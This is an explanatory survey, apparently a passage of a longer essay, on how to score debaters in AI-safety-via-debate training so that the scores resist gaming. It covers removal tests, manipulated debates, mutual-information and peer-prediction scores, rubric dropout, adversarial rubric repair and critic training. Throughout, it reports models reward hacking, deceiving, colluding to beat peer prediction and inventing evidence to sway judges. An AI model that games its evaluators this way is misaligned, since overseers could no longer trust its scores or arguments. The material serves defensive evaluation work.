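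Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ran a related test in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether two texts came from the same source document, using both true and shuffled pairs. The score is the model's accuracy on true pairs plus its accuracy on shuffled pairs, minus 1. A model that gets 90% of the true pairs and 80% of the shuffled pairs right scores 0.7.

The researchers then altered summaries of Reddit posts by switching the case of letters, changing the format, and adding filler characters or repeated patterns. Their measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating faithful summaries from bad ones. The same-source question scored 0.77 before the changes and between 0.71 and 0.76 after them. The same model scored only 0.54 to 0.67 when it judged quality instead, even with the source text to consult.

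For peer reviews, which are closer to a contested question, the same-source question scored only 0.54 without any attack. Robertson and Koyejo also didn't test writers who deliberately maximize their overlap with other texts, which a debater could easily do. A debater can pass a swap test with an empty restatement, because it names the right crux and contradicts the right claim, or with an invented fact about the opponent's own survey.

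### Rewarding persuasion

The main objection to the removal test is that it rewards any passage that changes readers' minds, whether or not it gives them a good reason. Training on such a score could make debaters more persuasive without improving their arguments.

The October 2026 study *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured how far rhetoric can move people's verdicts. Models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. Each side gave one speech to set the scene, one to argue its case and one to answer the opponent.

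The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's last two speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The four weaknesses were giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer text, overlooking fallacies, and trusting technical language. They made two versions for each combination of weakness, side and story, which gave 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four originals.

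The final analysis included 369 people, who each read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for the right answer. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

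Typical rhetorical tricks probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and had moved none of them the other way. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate. But if even part of the 8.6 points came from presentation, a removal test with these readers would have rewarded it.

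A defender of the test can reply that the score should count only the change in readers' confidence that remains after the opponent answers. If a passage lowers confidence from 60% to 45% and the opponent's answer brings it back to 57%, the passage would get credit for only 3 percentage points.

The study did not test this reply, because the researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so its rebuttal addressed the original wording. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants, which suggests that an opponent might weaken the manipulation by pointing it out. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

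If a change has to survive the opponent's answer to count, a spurious answer can cancel an honest argument, and an obfuscated argument can survive because the opponent can't find the false step. Speaking order also matters. Participants found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. An evaluator would therefore have to run each debate in both orders.

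It might also help to ask readers which evidence changed their minds. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a correlation, so directing readers to the evidence may not make them more accurate.

### Predicting what other people wrote

Some scores compare a text with texts that other people wrote independently about the same subject, instead of measuring whether it is good or convincing. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for reviews of scientific papers, where there is no correct review to compare against.

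Their score, GEM, estimates mutual information, the amount that one text reveals about another. Let x be the review under evaluation and y another person's review of the same paper. A language model calculates how likely y is with and without x in front of it:

GEM = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

If reading x makes y four times as likely, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that shared phrasing doesn't raise the score. A variant called GEM-S gives the scoring model the paper's abstract both with and without x, so repeating the abstract doesn't raise a review's score. In a debate, a statement of the crux could replace the abstract, which would serve the same purpose as subtracting the score of a bare restatement.

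The protection against gaming comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone alters x without learning more about the subject, such as by rewording it or adding meaningless filler, the true mutual information between x and y can't rise.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues checked how well their estimate follows the theorem by altering human reviews of 300 papers. They compared GEM with GPT-4o acting as a judge. The table gives the average change in score, in standard deviations:

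| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rewords it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rewords it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Someone adds meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Someone deletes every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| A model writes a new review from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |

Rewording and lengthening reviews raised GPT-4o's scores but not GEM's. GPT-4o even gave higher scores to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract. On a separate set of student reviews, though, GPT-4o's scores correlated slightly better with an instructor's grades (0.54) than GEM-S's did (0.48).

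A later paper, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested scores on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Again, model judges agreed best with people but were open to manipulation. The most robust score overall was a new one that splits the other person's text into single statements and uses a model to check which of them the candidate text supports. It then subtracts the support for statements about an unrelated subject. General remarks tend to support both sets, so they add little to the score.

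Xu, Lu and colleagues also show that if the estimated average never differs from the true mutual information by more than ε, manipulation can't raise the average score by more than 2ε. But the error has to stay within ε for manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be large for unusual text, which a debater trained on the score would have an incentive to write.

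Such scores depend on assumptions that a debate can easily violate. The two texts have to be independent apart from their shared subject, but debaters read each other's speeches, so the comparison texts would have to come from people outside the debate. The scoring model's probabilities also have to be accurate, and the comparison texts have to contain original human content. If every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

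The easiest way to game such a score is to write what everyone else is likely to write. Several large models scored above human reviewers on GEM. The researchers suspect that the models repeated strengths and weaknesses the papers' authors had already stated, which human reviewers tend to leave out. When the researchers gave the scoring model a summary of those points, human reviewers scored highest. In the free-bus debate, a debater could similarly list every common objection, while a sound argument that nobody else had thought of would earn little.

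### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses the same formula to encourage honest answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had several models answer a question and scored each answer by how much it helped a separate model, the expert, predict the other answers.

The guarantee assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. If starting beliefs differ, the guarantee can still approximately hold in a large and varied group.

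Qiu and colleagues tested the method in training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. These experiments tested the method against lies. The data-processing inequality should also protect it against rewording and lengthening, but only as far as the expert's estimates are accurate.

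The results are less encouraging for contested questions. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. One likely reason is that starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences, and on contested questions the dispute is often about those differences.

Groups of deceptive models can also defeat the method. In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. A smaller expert resisted this better, perhaps because it depended more on the answers it was shown.

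Peer prediction may suit the graders of a debate better than the debaters, because a debater with an assigned side has no honest answer to report. Graders form their own opinions, and the method could reward them for reporting those opinions. But if all the graders overrate confident prose, each grader's mistakes will help predict the others', and the method will reward the shared bias.

### Dropping criteria at random

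When a rubric stays the same throughout training, a model has time to find a superficial way to satisfy each criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore left out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They graded all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the answers stayed comparable.

GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions without influencing the training. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

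Dropping about half the criteria made little difference to the peak but slowed the decline. The stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% with the full rubric, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. These figures come from one run per condition.

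Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together solves this, and it improved the results further in both fields.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also explain mathematically why the method only slows reward hacking. Dropping criteria makes the reward noisier, especially for answers that owe their lead to a single criterion, but leaves each answer's average advantage over the others essentially unchanged. A debater that learns to name the crux would still gain from it on average, though less reliably. The method would have even less effect on a confident tone that helps on every criterion. It also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a requirement that the evidence be real.

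### Attacking the rubric before training

An evaluator can look for missing criteria by trying to cheat the rubric first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this process with language models:

1. An attacker writes a bad answer that meets every criterion.
2. A separate quality judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

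The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed the city in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric checks the location too.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Their repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers, accuracy reached only 71.7%.

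They also trained three models on the rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though many of the margins were small. These tests measured the quality of the trained models' answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the models had fewer ways to cheat.

In the free-bus debate, an attacker might cite "a survey of forty cities" that doesn't exist. The rubric could be revised to require debaters to identify the survey well enough for a reader to find it. The method fails if the quality judge misses the defect, because the rubric then stays unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the quality judge's errors can also enter the revised rubric. Because the rubric is finished before training starts, a debater may later find a trick that the attacker missed.

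### Letting an outside check decide

Reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC) is designed to adapt during training. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a writer and a critic together. The critic names one probable flaw in the writer's text, and an outside check determines whether the flaw is real. The critic is rewarded if it is, and the writer is rewarded if it isn't. A critic that objects to everything therefore earns nothing from its false objections, unlike the critic that Wells and colleagues trained to win a judge's verdict.

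For biographies, the check compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. The share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training achieved 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. For programming, the critic proposed a test that the program might fail. Training used only 9% of the problems that competing methods used, and raised the average score on a set of coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2.

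The method depends on continuing to train the critic. When the researchers stopped training it, the writer learned to avoid its objections. In programming, the share of the critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds. In the biographies, the writer stated fewer facts. A slightly higher share of them were correct than with the full method, but there were fewer correct facts in total.

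When the researchers replaced the outside check with random answers, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. Less severe errors did less harm, since the programming results improved even with an imperfect check. But systematic errors could be worse than random ones, because the writer can learn to exploit them.

Nobody can look up the answer to a contested question, such as whether buses should be free, or how much one town's traffic counts should change a reader's mind. Only narrow facts can be checked, such as a quotation or the existence of a survey. A critic trained on such checks would make inventing evidence risky but do nothing about objections that are true but irrelevant.

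An evaluator could ask a model judge to decide the remaining disputes, such as whether an objection is relevant. But this would bring back the original problem, because the debaters could then learn to persuade that judge.

### Comparing the designs

Nobody has tested these designs on crux engagement, so the entries in the table are based on how each design works and on its results on other tasks.

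| Design | Empty restatement | Spurious rebuttal | Claim inflation | Convenient crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of four ratings | Scores near zero if the judge notices the missing reason | Scores high if the judge believes it | Loses points if the judge recognizes padding | Scores low if the judge rates centrality against the main question |
| Removal test | Scores near zero unless its style sways readers | Scores high if readers believe it | Gains little if the evaluator removes related claims together | Scores low if someone else chose the crux |
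| Removal test after an answer | Same as above | Scores low if the opponent can expose it | Helps if the opponent runs out of room | Same as above |
| Swap test | Can pass | Fails if generic, passes if specific | Passes if each claim is specific | Can pass |
| Comparison with independent texts | Earns little if the scoring model already has the crux | Earns little unless the error is common | Pays if the claims are common ones | Earns little if the other writers ignore the point |
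| Random dropping of criteria | Becomes a less reliable trick | Still works if the judge believes it | Still works | Still works |
| Attack and repair | Fails once the attacker has tried it | Fails if the quality judge detects it | Fails if the quality judge counts it as a defect | Depends on the attacker and the quality judge |
| Critic with an outside check | Contains nothing to check | Fails if the false part is checkable | Works with true but trivial claims | Works with true claims |

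Spurious rebuttals are the hardest problem, because an objection that is specific, plausible and uncheckable can get past all eight designs. An outside check catches false statements of fact, and an opponent's answer may expose some of the other spurious rebuttals. Convenient cruxes are easier to deal with, since fixing the crux in advance removes most of the opportunity to choose a convenient one, whatever score the evaluator uses.

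The designs also work at different stages, so an evaluator can combine them. Before training, attack and repair could improve a rubric based on the four ratings. During training, the evaluator could drop criteria at random and run outside checks on disputed facts, while keeping the word limits and claim budgets. Removal tests need several readers for every passage, so they are better for checking a sample of debates than for grading all of them.

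### Testing a score before use

The following procedure moves from cheap tests to expensive ones, and a score that fails at any stage needs repair before it goes further.

1. **Plant fakes.** Take several hundred honest replies and make altered copies. In one copy, remove the reasons. In others, replace the evidence with an invention, add trivial claims, or move the argument to a convenient crux. The score should fall each time. It should not rise when someone merely rewords a reply, adds filler or makes the tone more confident. Include some concessions and fair restatements to see whether the score punishes them.
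2. **Select for the score.** Have people rate 100 replies to the same speech without knowing how the score ranks them, and repeat this for many speeches. If the human ratings stop rising near the top while the score keeps climbing, the score is not safe to optimize that far.
3. **Train briefly with other judges watching.** Every 20 steps or so, have a stronger judge from a different model family grade the debates without influencing the training. People should grade a sample as well. Stop when their ratings level off or fall while the training score still rises.

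Passing the first test is only limited evidence that a score resists gaming. A judge that overrates none of 300 fakes could still overrate about 1% of such fakes in general. At that rate, a debater that wrote 100 of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one that the judge overrates, and selection for high scores would favor it. The test should also include fakes from an attacker that can see the score, because fakes made by a fixed recipe cover only the tricks that the evaluator already knows.

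In the third test, some of the outside judges should rate the debates without the rubric, because even a stronger judge will repeat any design error in a rubric it uses.

Selecting among scores can exploit a judge's errors even if that judge was kept out of training. If an evaluator tries ten versions of a score and keeps the one whose debaters the outside judge rates highest, this best-of-10 selection favors versions that benefit from the judge's mistakes. A new group of people should therefore rate the debates only after the evaluator has chosen a version.
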